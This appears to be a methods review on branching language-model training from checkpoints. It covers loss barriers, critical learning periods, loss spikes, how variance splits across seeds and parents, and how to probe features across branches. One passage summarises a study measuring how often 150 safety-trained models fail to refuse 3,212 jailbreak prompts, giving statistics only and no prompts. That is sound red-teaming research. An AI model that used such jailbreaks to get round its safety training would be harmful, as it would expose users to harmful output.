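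The barriers probably reflect real differences between the networks, not just differences in how their neurons are ordered. Reordering the neurons within a layer leaves a network's function unchanged, but mixing the weights of the original and reordered versions usually gives a network that performs badly (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024, *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*). Kwok and colleagues therefore searched for a reordering that would remove the barriers between their copies, and the one they found did not lower them. The search is approximate and may have missed a better reordering, but the copies with higher barriers also had less similar activations.

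However, a low barrier doesn't guarantee the same features. Kwok and colleagues found differences in activations even between networks with no barrier, and they note that such networks can perform differently on individual examples. Measuring the barrier therefore can't replace measuring the feature in each branch.

### Longer pretraining and fine-tuning

A fine-tuning experiment has two branch points to choose: the pretraining checkpoint it starts from and the fine-tuning step at which the copies separate. Earlier disturbances during fine-tuning produced larger barriers, as in the image networks, but starting from earlier pretraining checkpoints did not.

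Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a re-creation of Google's BERT language model with public checkpoints, from pretraining steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000. The barriers were largest when fine-tuning started from the last checkpoint on two tasks, QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They also fine-tuned the 1-billion-weight OLMo model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, starting after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Longer pretraining again led to larger barriers.

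Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining overfits the model to its pretraining data and leaves it brittle, citing MultiBERT's lower accuracy at the last checkpoint when tested before fine-tuning. This is weak support, because accuracy on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning was close to chance (50%) at every checkpoint. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint had the best QNLI accuracy, at 91%, compared with 84% for the first, though each fine-tuning result averages only two runs. It is safer to conclude that a finished model is not necessarily a low-noise branch point, even when it fine-tunes well.

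### How disagreement falls with shared training

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measured the predictions of branched language models directly, without using barriers. Its models read text byte by byte and had between 0.8 million and 170 million weights. Each parent trained on 200 bytes of text per weight. Branches left the parent after 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes per weight and trained on the remaining text in a new order.

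The measure of disagreement comes from pooling the two models. The pooled prediction averages their log-probabilities for each possible next byte and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The spread is how much lower the pooled loss is than the average loss of the two models. It is zero if they always agree. The researchers divided the spread between parent and branch by the spread between two models with different initial weights and data orders, which gives the retained share $R$. On held-out text from the training collection, they fitted

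$$1 - R \approx 0.846 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.467}$$

where $b/T$ is the share of training that the two models have in common. On text published after the training collection, the fit was nearly the same, with a factor of 0.857 and an exponent of 0.445. Both are close to a square-root law. The table compares the first fit with the measurements from the five model sizes it covers.

| Training in common | Spread retained, fitted | Spread retained, measured |
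|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% | 90–95% |
| 2.5% | 85% | 83–89% |
| 12.5% | 68% | 66–70% |
| 62.5% | 32% | 25–38% |

These numbers show no branch point at which the models suddenly become stable. Two models that shared the first eighth of training still disagreed about two-thirds as much as unrelated models. Final weights, however, became very similar with late branching, with the correlation between parent and branch rising from 0.37–0.58 at the earliest branch point to 0.94–0.97 at the latest.

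The law comes from a small experiment, with one parent, one unrelated model and one branch per branch point at each size. The researchers left the smallest model out of the fit because its earliest branch disagreed with the parent slightly more than the unrelated model did. The formula also fails at the end of training, where it predicts that about 15% of the spread remains between two identical copies. At the latest branch point, larger models generally retained more of the spread, from 25% at 2.7 million weights to 38% at 170 million. Applying the law to a model with billions of weights would mean extrapolating well beyond the sizes tested.

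Lower spread helps a causal experiment because it makes a given effect easier to detect. When predictions are close together, the spread behaves like a variance, so keeping 32% of it means keeping about 57% of the standard deviation. A particular feature may not follow the same curve as next-byte predictions, and the treatment may also have less effect at a late branch point.

### Noise and treatment are different

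The choice of branch point $k$ can affect both $\bar\delta_k$, the average effect of a treatment that begins there, and $s_k$, the standard deviation of the measurement across control branches from $k$ that differ only by chance. The ratio $\bar\delta_k / s_k$ largely determines how easily the experiment can detect the effect.

The effect of the treatment and the effect of noise don't always change together. If someone fine-tunes a finished English model on French answers, every copy will probably answer in French whatever the data order, so the treatment has a large effect and the noise has a small one. Near the start of training, changing a few documents could send a copy to a different basin without changing the average score across many copies.

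Kwok and colleagues found evidence that the kind of change also matters. They compared disturbances in the direction of an extra training step with disturbances in a random direction. At the start of training, both produced large barriers. Later, networks tolerated the random disturbances better. They warn that stability to training noise may not carry over to other kinds of disturbance, and altered data are another kind.

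Fixing the noise only partly separates the two quantities. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) uses the same noise for networks trained on different data so that any instability must come from the data, since the networks would otherwise be identical. But if changing a single weight can separate two copies, almost any edit to the data will too, regardless of its content. Placebo branches therefore matter most at early branch points. Sharing noise within pairs also helps less there, because the branches soon respond differently to the same batches.

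### Critical periods

Some data have a lasting effect only if the network trains on them at a certain stage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, took the idea from animal development, where an uncorrected cataract in infancy can permanently damage vision. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 pictures blurred by shrinking them to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After a chosen number of epochs (passes through the dataset), they switched to the sharp pictures and trained for another 160 epochs.

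Networks that trained on blurred pictures for more than the first 40–60 epochs never fully recovered, even after 160 more epochs on sharp pictures. In the worst cases, their error was three times that of the control, which had trained on the same number of sharp pictures.

A second experiment used a 40-epoch blurred period that started at different points in training. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, in the middle of rapid learning. Blurring later had little or no effect.

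Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the labels had no lasting effect once the normal data returned, so the damage from blurring did not come from disrupted training in general. Replacing the pictures with random noise did some harm, but less than blurring. Achille and colleagues think the networks learned to ignore fine detail from blurred pictures, but learned nothing about pictures from noise. The critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, though it lasted longer, so a falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

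*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) later reproduced the blur experiment in a ResNet-18, with accuracies about one point lower than in the original. It also trained networks on only 1,000 pictures before switching to the full dataset, and long first phases reduced final accuracy even more than blurring did. Those pictures were sharp, so early training can do lasting damage even when it doesn't teach a network to ignore fine detail. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found much of the same behaviour in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically.

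A network can become less sensitive to noise long before it becomes less sensitive to a treatment such as blurring. In Kwok and colleagues' ResNet-20, sensitivity to a tiny disturbance dropped sharply within 125 steps, about a third of the first epoch. In Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20, training noise no longer affected which basin the network ended in after about five epochs. Sensitivity to blur peaked around epoch 30. The networks and learning rates differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. An experimenter could wait until epoch 5 to avoid noise and still find the effect of blurring, but would probably miss it by waiting until the network's accuracy had levelled off.

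Achille and colleagues also found a measurement that may help choose branch points without training any branches. The Fisher information of the weights measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on them. Its total is the average of $\lVert \nabla_W \log p_W(y \mid x) \rVert^2$, the squared size of the gradient of the log-probability of a label $y$ drawn from the network's own predictions. In a network trained normally, this total rose early and then fell, closely following how sensitive the network was to blur at each stage. This is a correlation in small image networks, so a similar rise and fall in a language model would be a reason to try a branch point there, but not evidence of a critical period.

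### The same batches from another checkpoint

A branching experiment can also keep the data the same and change the checkpoint. Google's developers did this with PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion weights. Its loss spiked roughly 20 times during training. According to *COPUS*, the developers recovered from each spike by restarting from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipping the data that had triggered it.

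In their 2022 paper *PaLM*, Chowdhery and colleagues tested whether bad data alone caused loss spikes. They took the batches from around a spike and trained on them from a different, earlier checkpoint. No spike occurred, so the original spike depended on both the data and the model's state. In Rothman's terms, each was one component of a sufficient cause.

Reports on newer models support the same conclusion. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training a 300-billion-weight model, attributes spikes to interactions between the data and the optimizer state. Its training program skips the update at a spike and puts the skipped data back into later batches at random. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) also tried skipping batches with unusually high loss and returning to an earlier optimizer state, but new spikes followed. Removing a trigger apparently leaves the model as unstable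 as before, so another batch can cause a new spike.

The loss can spike even when the training data doesn't vary. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, whose product must match a target number. If $\eta(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ is greater than 2, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each training step overshoots the target by more than the last. In one example with a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps before the weights settle where the loss surface is flatter. There is only one training example, so the spike depends entirely on the weights and the learning rate. It is still unknown whether spikes in large models arise this way.

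*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two checkpoints only 500 steps apart led to opposite outcomes. During training of a 375-billion-weight model, spikes kept occurring just after step 200,500. The program resumed from that step's checkpoint more than forty times without getting past them. Training continued only after engineers went back to step 200,000. This was a repair rather than a controlled experiment, so it doesn't separate the effect of the model's state from the effects of other things that may have changed with the restart.

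### Finding when a cause acts

Branching from one checkpoint shows whether a change matters from that step onwards, and branching from several can show when it matters. In the two main designs, the change starts at the branch point and either continues to the end of training or lasts for a limited stretch before the branch returns to the original data, as in the 40-epoch blur experiment.

The two designs can give different answers. In the invented bracket example, the researchers replaced code with prose from step 20,000 to step 30,000, and average accuracy fell from 88% to 74%. Suppose they add more branch points, train enough branches at each to make noise negligible, and end every branch at step 30,000.

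| Branch point | Accuracy if code is absent to the end | Accuracy if code is absent until the next branch point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 87 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 85 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 78 |
| 25,000 | 87 | 87 |

A model that never trains on code scores 51%, about the same as guessing. The branch at step 25,000 shows a drop of only 1 point, because the control had already learned most of what it needed by then. If the researchers had branched only at that step, they might have concluded that the model doesn't learn about brackets from code.

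The stretch from step 10,000 to step 20,000 is harder to interpret because the effect of removing code there depends on how much code follows. Starting the removal at step 10,000 instead of 20,000 lowers the result by another 14 points, from 74% to 60%. If code returns at step 20,000, the loss is only 3 points, because the model makes up most of what it missed. The limited removals starting at step 0 and step 20,000 lead to losses of 1 and 10 points, so the model recovers least from a gap between steps 20,000 and 25,000.

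A null result from a late branch can have several explanations. The cause may have already acted, leaving the feature in the weights at the branch point. The treatment may need more steps than remain, or a higher learning rate than the schedule still provides. Or the data may never have mattered. Only earlier branches can distinguish a cause that had already acted from data that never mattered. A positive result from an early branch doesn't show when the treatment acted, because a treatment that runs from step 0 to the end could have acted at any point.

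Comparisons between branch points are fairer if the stretches contain the same number of steps and the same amount of the data under test, but the first two stretches in the table are twice as long as the others. The learning rate should also be the same in each stretch, which is another reason to use a parent with a long constant phase. If that is impossible, it can help to run a control like Frankle and colleagues', which gives every branch the same schedule and number of steps after the branch point, and check whether the pattern remains.

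### Placing the branch points

Researchers can start choosing a branch point by looking at how the feature developed in the parent run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) chose checkpoints for studying grammatical features by looking for sudden changes in accuracy and activations. In a 1-billion-weight Pythia model, accuracy on grammar tests that included subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 60 to 2,000 of 143,000. In an OLMo model of the same size, the changes came in stages, at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens.

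Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss such an early change. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens, roughly one every 20 billion, to find the order in which models acquire simple skills. At that spacing, Pythia's entire rise in grammatical accuracy would fall in the first gap. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) instead saved checkpoints at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800, because behaviour changes fastest early in training and saving every step would take too much storage. For OLMo 2, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used checkpoints that double from step 1,000 to step 512,000, with more closely spaced ones near the end of the run.

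Spacing branch points by doubling is also a sensible default, with extra ones around the feature's rise and at least one well before it. The early one is needed because the data responsible for the feature may start to affect the model before the feature is measurable. The later experiments on induction heads, circuits that copy repeated text, also depend on branching inside a short window.

The best branch point may differ between kinds of data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used 154 checkpoints from each of 18 Pythia models to estimate how far individual examples moved the models towards their final weights. Literature had more influence early in training, and science and mathematics had more later. The estimates involve no retraining and concern the weights as a whole, so they don't show when each kind of data produces a given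 feature.

If removing the data from step 16,000 until the end of training has an effect, but removing it from step 32,000 does not, the next branch point can be halfway between them, at step 24,000. Four rounds of halving narrow the interval from 16,000 steps to 1,000. This works only if the effect shrinks steadily as the branch point moves later. It could fail with a temporary treatment like the 40-epoch blur, whose effect first grew and then fell, because branch points on either side of the peak might both show no effect.

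It is worth repeating the experiment from a neighbouring checkpoint before relying on an important branch point. Most neighbouring checkpoints should give similar results. If they don't, as with steps 200,000 and 200,500 of *K2-Horizon*, the effect may come from an unusual state of the model rather than from that stage of training.

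## How much do branches differ when nothing is deliberately changed?

An experimenter can't tell whether a result is unusual without knowing how much control branches differ from one another. In the invented bracket example, three control branches that differed only in their seeds scored 88%, 92% and 84%. If the researchers had run only one branch of each kind, with unmatched seeds, they might have compared a control score of 84% with a treated score of 91% and concluded that removing code helps. Other seeds would have given 92% against 61%, an apparent loss of 31 points, when the average loss was 14 points.

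Even with shared seeds, the experimenter needs several control branches to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

### Where the differences come from

| Source | What varies | How to measure it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Parent seed | Initial weights and data order before the branch point | Branch from several parents, with the same seeds afterwards |
| Data order | Order of the remaining data | Reshuffle only that data |
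| New weights | A classifier or adapter added at the branch point | Change only the seed for the added weights |
| Sampling in training | Dropout, or the answers generated in reinforcement learning | Change only the sampling seed |
| Hardware | Rounding | Repeat a branch with every seed fixed |
| Evaluation | Test questions, sampled answers, training of a classifier that reads the feature | Test the same finished branch again |

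Not every experiment has all six. Fine-tuning BERT for a classification task adds a new classifier with random weights on top of the model. Fine-tuning a modern chat model usually keeps the existing output layer, so it adds no new weights unless the experimenter trains an adapter, which is a small added module.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose an experimenter trains several control branches from each of several parents and tests each branch more than once. The score from test $m$ of branch $j$ from parent $i$ is

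$$Y_{ijm} = \mu + P_i + B_{ij} + E_{ijm}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $P_i$ is the parent's deviation from it, $B_{ij}$ is the branch's deviation from its parent's average, and $E_{ijm}$ is the error in that test. If the three parts are independent, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma_P^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2$$

Truong's split of the variation between checkpoints and between pairs was a calculation of this kind.

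The branch variance $\sigma_B^2$ includes variation from data order, new weights, sampling and hardware. A crossed design separates these sources by running every value of one seed with every value of another. The table extends the bracket example to two more parents, with the same three data orders for each parent. Parent A's scores come from the three earlier control branches.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average |
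|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 88 | 92 | 84 | 88 |
| Parent B | 83 | 84 | 79 | 82 |
| Parent C | 93 | 94 | 95 | 94 |
| Average | 88 | 90 | 86 | 88 |

To find what neither parent nor order explains, take each score, subtract its row average and its column average, and add the overall average. The squares of the nine remainders sum to 24. Dividing by $(3-1)(3-1) = 4$ gives a remainder variance $\hat\sigma_R^2$ of 6. With $I$ parents and $J$ orders, the other two parts are

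$$\hat\sigma_P^2 = s^2_{\text{rows}} - \frac{\hat\sigma_R^2}{J}, \qquad \hat\sigma_O^2 = s^2_{\text{columns}} - \frac{\hat\sigma_R^2}{I}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the row or column averages. The subtraction is needed because remainders alone would make the averages differ a little. Here the parent variance is $36 - 2 = 34$ and the order variance is $4 - 2 = 2$. Parents account for 81% of the total, data order for 5%, and the remainder for 14%. (An estimate can come out negative, which usually means the true value is close to zero.)

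The remaining variation comes from hardware, evaluation noise, and any tendency for a data order to work better with one parent than another. Training each combination of parent and data order twice with all seeds fixed would separate that tendency from hardware and evaluation noise. If the branches add new weights, their initialization can be a third factor in the grid.

Three parents give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between parents, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 38 points. This standard deviation can't be estimated from one parent.

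If treated and control branches share a parent, $P_i$ cancels from the difference between them, so a large parent variance doesn't necessarily hide a treatment effect. The difference still includes the variation in the effect itself from parent to parent.

### A hundred copies of one checkpoint

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same public checkpoint. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the classifier. The task, MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

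On new MNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of labels on average. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, which is built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that relies on it will wrongly answer that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

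On such swaps of subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. The choice of test sentences can't explain this spread, since with 1,000 sentence pairs it would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points. Other features hardly varied under the same recipe. For example, when the first sentence was passive ("the senators were helped by the managers"), every copy scored 4% or less.

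*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that the 100 copies fall into two groups, with low loss barriers within each group and higher ones between them. Models in the larger group tended to use sentence structure, while those in the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. The researchers measured the barriers on ordinary MNLI examples, so they could find the groups without using HANS. They found similar groups in models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing.

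Juneja and colleagues also tracked those question models during fine-tuning. Models near the boundary between the two groups sometimes drifted towards the group that generalised better, but models well inside either group moved further into it. Training the branches for longer would not necessarily make them more alike.

However, Juneja and colleagues found that models near the boundary between the groups behave somewhat like models in the other group. Group membership explained only part of the spread in scores. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore slightly overstates the match when it describes dividing the models by barrier as essentially equivalent to dividing them by HANS score.

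### How much depends on the parent

McCoy and colleagues started from a single pretrained BERT, so they could only guess that repeating the pretraining would add variation. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, 2021) tested this by pretraining BERT models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and fine-tuning each model five times. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (*The MultiBERTs*, 2021) pretrained standard-size BERT 25 times and also fine-tuned each model five times.

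If a run answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the variance of its result is $p(1-p)$. Two independent runs differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance. The share of the variance that arises after the branch point is therefore how often branches of the same parent disagree, divided by how often branches of different parents disagree.

| Test and model | Disagreement, same parent | Disagreement, different parents | Share arising after the branch point |
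|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, smallest BERT (Zhong and colleagues) | 7.2% | 10.7% | 67% |
| MNLI, standard BERT (Zhong and colleagues) | 8.5% | 10.6% | 80% |
| MNLI, large BERT (Zhong and colleagues) | 8.6% | 10.1% | 85% |
| MNLI, standard BERT (Sellam and colleagues) | 6.4% | 9.9% | 65% |
| HANS, shortcut fails (Sellam and colleagues) | 11.7% | 18.1% | 65% |

Most of the variation in single answers came from fine-tuning. The two projects measured its share at 80% and 65% for models of the same size. They pretrained with different text lengths, among other differences, so architecture alone does not determine the share.

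The parent mattered more for a measure of gender bias. Sellam and colleagues trained small classifiers to work out whom a pronoun refers to, using features from each frozen BERT model. They then measured how strongly the classifiers' errors correlated with the real share of women and men in each occupation. Averaged over five classifiers per parent, this correlation had a standard deviation of 0.11 between parents. The averages for groups of five classifiers drawn at random from all parents had a standard deviation of 0.05. Based on these rounded figures, the parent accounts for at least about two thirds of the variance between single classifiers. The researchers confirmed a difference between two of the parents by training 25 classifiers on each. The average correlations were 0.37 and 0.57.

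They also branched all 25 parents, continuing pretraining for 50,000 steps on text in which some male and female pronouns had been swapped. Bias correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. These ranges overlap, but the branches averaged 0.16 lower than their own parents (p = 0.001). The experiment had no control branches trained for another 50,000 steps on ordinary text, so the extra training itself may have caused some of the fall.

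To calculate the uncertainty, Sellam and colleagues repeatedly resampled both the parents and the test items, with replacement, and recalculated the result each time. When they compared these branches with models pretrained on swapped text from the start, the difference had a p-value of 0.13. Resampling only the parents would have lowered it to 0.005, and resampling only the test items to 0.053.

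### A crossed design with 150 newer models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a larger design of the same kind in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 1-billion-weight models pretrained on 25 data collections, with three seeds for each. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the data in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. They sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts written to get around that training, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

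These rates correlated at 0.984 between two models with the same parent, at 0.811 when the parents had different pretraining seeds, and at 0.779 when the pretraining data differed too. If the rates vary by about the same amount in every model, these correlations can be read as shares of variance. About 78% of the variation between prompts was common to all models, 3% depended on the pretraining data, 17% on the parent's pretraining seed, and 2% on safety-training order.

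Among models with the same pretraining data, the parent therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the variance in which prompts a model fails on. In the BERT experiments, the parent accounted for between a seventh and a third of the variance in single MNLI answers. Part of this gap probably comes from the measurements, because a single answer near the border between two labels flips easily, while a rate over 20 answers changes gradually. The BERT branches also added a classifier with random initial weights, which Chang and colleagues' models did not have.

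The split changes again for a model's average failure rate over all prompts. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance, the parent for 32%, and the order of safety training for 19%. The intervals are wide (12–70% for the data), but the results suggest that data can strongly affect how often a behaviour occurs while having little effect on which prompts produce it. Experimenters therefore need to split the variance for the specific outcome they are studying.

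Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, keeping the initial weights and data order identical but using different hardware and software from the original. Models from these three runs correlated at only 0.844, not much above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data. The two new runs differed less from each other in hardware and software, but their models still correlated at only 0.851. So over a full pretraining run, small numerical differences produced nearly as much variation as a new seed.

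They tried two further runs, each taking its initial weights from one earlier run and its data order from another. Models that shared only initial weights or only data order correlated at 0.822, and models that shared neither correlated at 0.823, so neither factor had a detectable effect by itself. The models with a common parent were alike because they shared a trained checkpoint, and sharing only its seed would not have made them as similar. This result comes from one collection of data and a few runs, but it fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that a tiny change at the start of training can make two copies of a model diverge.

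Evidence from larger models is limited because training them takes so much compute. Chang and colleagues report that another group's ten pretraining runs with 7 billion weights each took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Chang and colleagues compared models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion weights, and found that having the same parent mattered at every size. The same shares may not hold in models hundreds of times larger.

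### Noise in the evaluation

Some of the difference in score between two branches is specific to the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. Test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar pairs was only 0.21 points, so only 7% of the variance in test scores reflected real differences in accuracy. The runs that scored in the top 15% on one set of pairs averaged only 0.09 points higher than the other runs on a second set.

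For the large version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so about 86% of the variance was real. A bigger model can therefore vary more between fine-tuning runs, though on MNLI Zhong and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.2 points for both sizes.

Noise in the evaluation also makes correlations too low. Chang and colleagues corrected for it by dividing the correlation between models $a$ and $b$ by the reliability of their measurements:

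$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

They estimated the reliability $\rho$ by splitting each model's 20 answers into two halves, correlating the halves, and adjusting the result upwards to reflect the full set of 20. If two models correlate at 0.76 and each has a reliability of 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.80. Without correcting for reliability, even two identical models would appear to differ.

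Apparent differences between branches may also come from the test questions. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found large differences in gender-bias scores between pretraining seeds, but suspected that small or poor-quality tests caused them. The MultiBERTs experiment shows that such differences can be real. For a new measure, both explanations are plausible until someone retests the same branches with different questions.

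### Why equal averages can hide different features

*PolyPythias* repeats the pretraining of five small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of ten seeds per size. In general, models of the same size had similar accuracy across seeds, and simple classifiers could extract similar amounts of grammatical and other linguistic information from their activations. The models' answers to individual questions were much less consistent across seeds.

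van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. After about 10,000 steps it settled near 0.5. If a question has four equally popular answers, this means that two models agree about 62% of the time. Kappa had been higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000. The researchers think this is because the untrained models all began with the same wrong answers, so early agreement is not necessarily a sign of shared learning.

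Differences in single answers largely cancel in an average. Suppose two models disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, and on each of these a coin toss decides which model is right. The standard deviation of one model's accuracy is then

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

For Zhong and colleagues' standard BERT, $d$ is 0.085. With the 9,815 questions in the MNLI set that McCoy and colleagues used, $s$ is 0.21 points, close to the 0.2 points that Zhong and colleagues measured. So accuracy can look stable even if the models answer hundreds of questions differently.

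The errors on HANS all have a common cause, so cancellation doesn't explain those results. A model that relies on word overlap makes the same mistake on every subject–object swap. This doesn't show up in the MNLI average because MNLI contains too few examples on which the shortcut fails. Training rewards the correct label, which two different rules can produce almost equally often.

A feature can also be too rare to noticeably affect the average loss. If it improves the prediction of one token in 100,000 by 2 units of loss, it lowers the average by only 0.00002, far less than the differences that rounding alone caused in the one-bit language models. To detect such a feature, the experimenter has to test the models on texts where it matters.

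### Features that appear at random times

Branches differ partly in when a feature forms. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of the same five sizes, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. They counted a model as able to do this if the correct number was its most likely next token at the end of training. They then searched earlier checkpoints to find when this first happened.

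The ability appeared at widely different steps. Some of the smallest models never acquired it, but all ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also acquired it earlier on average. In each run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so the abruptness wasn't just a result of the pass mark.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model takes information from. Copying the patterns of 16 attention heads (units that each compute their own pattern) from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it recovered most of the improvement. They also trained separate one-layer models on a task where each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The models learned these dependencies in sudden steps, and the order and timing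 of the steps changed with the seed. When the researchers biased attention towards the right bits, learning became smooth and almost immediate.

The timing of the jump in Pythia has been attributed to the initial weights. But in *PolyPythias* the seed changes both the weights and the data, so comparing ten such runs can't separate their effects. Branches from a checkpoint just before the jump could show how much its timing can still vary.

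Random timing can make a delay look like prevention. Suppose the bracket feature forms at steps 22,000, 25,000 and 29,000 in three control branches, and at 27,000, 31,000 and 36,000 in three treated branches. A test at step 30,000 finds it in all three controls but only one treated branch. At step 40,000, all six have it. The treatment delayed the feature by about 6,000 steps on average but did not prevent it.

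For outcomes like this, the experimenter should record the step at which the feature forms in each branch. If a branch ends before the feature forms, we know only that the formation step is later than the final step. Dropping these branches would make the feature appear to form earlier than it does. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, handles these cases correctly.

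If only the final results are available, a count of the branches that solved the task is more informative than their average score. Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier findings by Zhao and colleagues that models with different seeds tend to either solve a task reliably or fail it completely. If five branches score 95% and five score 5%, the mean is 50%, which is far from every branch's score, and a standard interval around it doesn't show that there are two groups.

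Even when every branch agrees, a feature's true frequency is uncertain. If the feature forms in three of three branches, an exact 95% interval for that frequency runs from 29% to 100%. For ten of ten, it runs from 69% to 100%. The sample standard deviation is zero in both cases, which would wrongly suggest that chance plays no part. Continuous scores should not be reduced to counts, because labeling a score of 79% "absent" and 81% "present" discards information and makes two similar branches look like opposites.

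A whole run can also occasionally fail. In *PolyPythias*, two of the ten runs with 410 million weights had loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy. Their weights began to follow a different path well before their scores dropped, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably. Stopping apparently bad branches early would therefore be unsafe. Removing them afterwards can also bias the comparison, because the treatment may have caused the failures. It is better to report every branch, and to set any exclusion rule before training and apply it equally to both groups.

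## How can the same feature be recognised in every branch?

To count the branches in which a feature formed, the experimenter needs a measurement that works equally well in every branch. Training can change how the model's activations represent a feature without removing it. A classifier fitted on one branch may then fail on another, and the experimenter will wrongly report that the feature was lost.

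At each token, a layer of the model produces a list of activations, which has 2,048 numbers in the 1-billion-weight Pythia model. We can treat this list as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. Many features correspond roughly to a direction in that space, so the more strongly a feature is present, the further the point lies in its direction. Training can change the direction without weakening the feature.

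Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked features across 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. In the 160-million-parameter model, most features turned sharply around step 1,000, to directions almost at right angles to their old ones. They then turned slowly enough that their final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000.

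### Fixed and refitted probes

The bracket classifier in the invented example is a linear probe. It computes $w \cdot a + b$ from the activations $a$ and outputs "open" if the result is positive. To fit it, the experimenter runs labelled texts through the model, finds the direction $w$ and offset $b$ that best separate open from closed brackets, and tests the probe on other texts.

The simplest approach is to fit the probe once, on the parent, and apply it unchanged to every branch. Suppose an open bracket moves the activations 1.5 standard deviations of noise to one side of the dividing line, and a closed bracket moves them equally far to the other side. If the feature's direction turns by $\theta$ in a branch, only a fraction $\cos\theta$ of this movement lies along the old direction. With equal noise in every direction, the probe's accuracy is $\Phi(1.5\cos\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is the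 cumulative normal distribution.

| Angle turned since the parent | Accuracy of fixed probe | Accuracy of refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 93% | 93% |
| 30° | 90% | 93% |
| 60° | 77% | 93% |
| 85° | 55% | 93% |

A fixed probe can work well in a short branch from a late checkpoint, where the feature's direction turns too little to affect accuracy much. But a probe fitted on Pythia at step 500 would be nearly useless by step 2,000. The bias is worst if the treatment makes the direction turn further than in the control branches, because the probe's lower accuracy then looks like an effect of the treatment on the feature itself.

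A fixed probe can also fail because the activations have shifted as a whole, which pushes the probe towards the same answer for every text. Choosing a new $b$ in each branch while keeping $w$ corrects this. If a fixed probe scores well, the result is fairly convincing, because the probe was not fitted to the branch.

Refitting the whole probe in each branch solves the problem of a feature's direction turning between branches, but the new probe may predict the label from other information in the activations, even if the model has no such feature. With 2,048 activations and only 1,000 labelled examples, a linear probe can usually separate the examples perfectly under any labels, including random ones. Testing on new texts detects that kind of memorising, but it does not detect a probe that predicts open brackets from, say, the identity of the current token.

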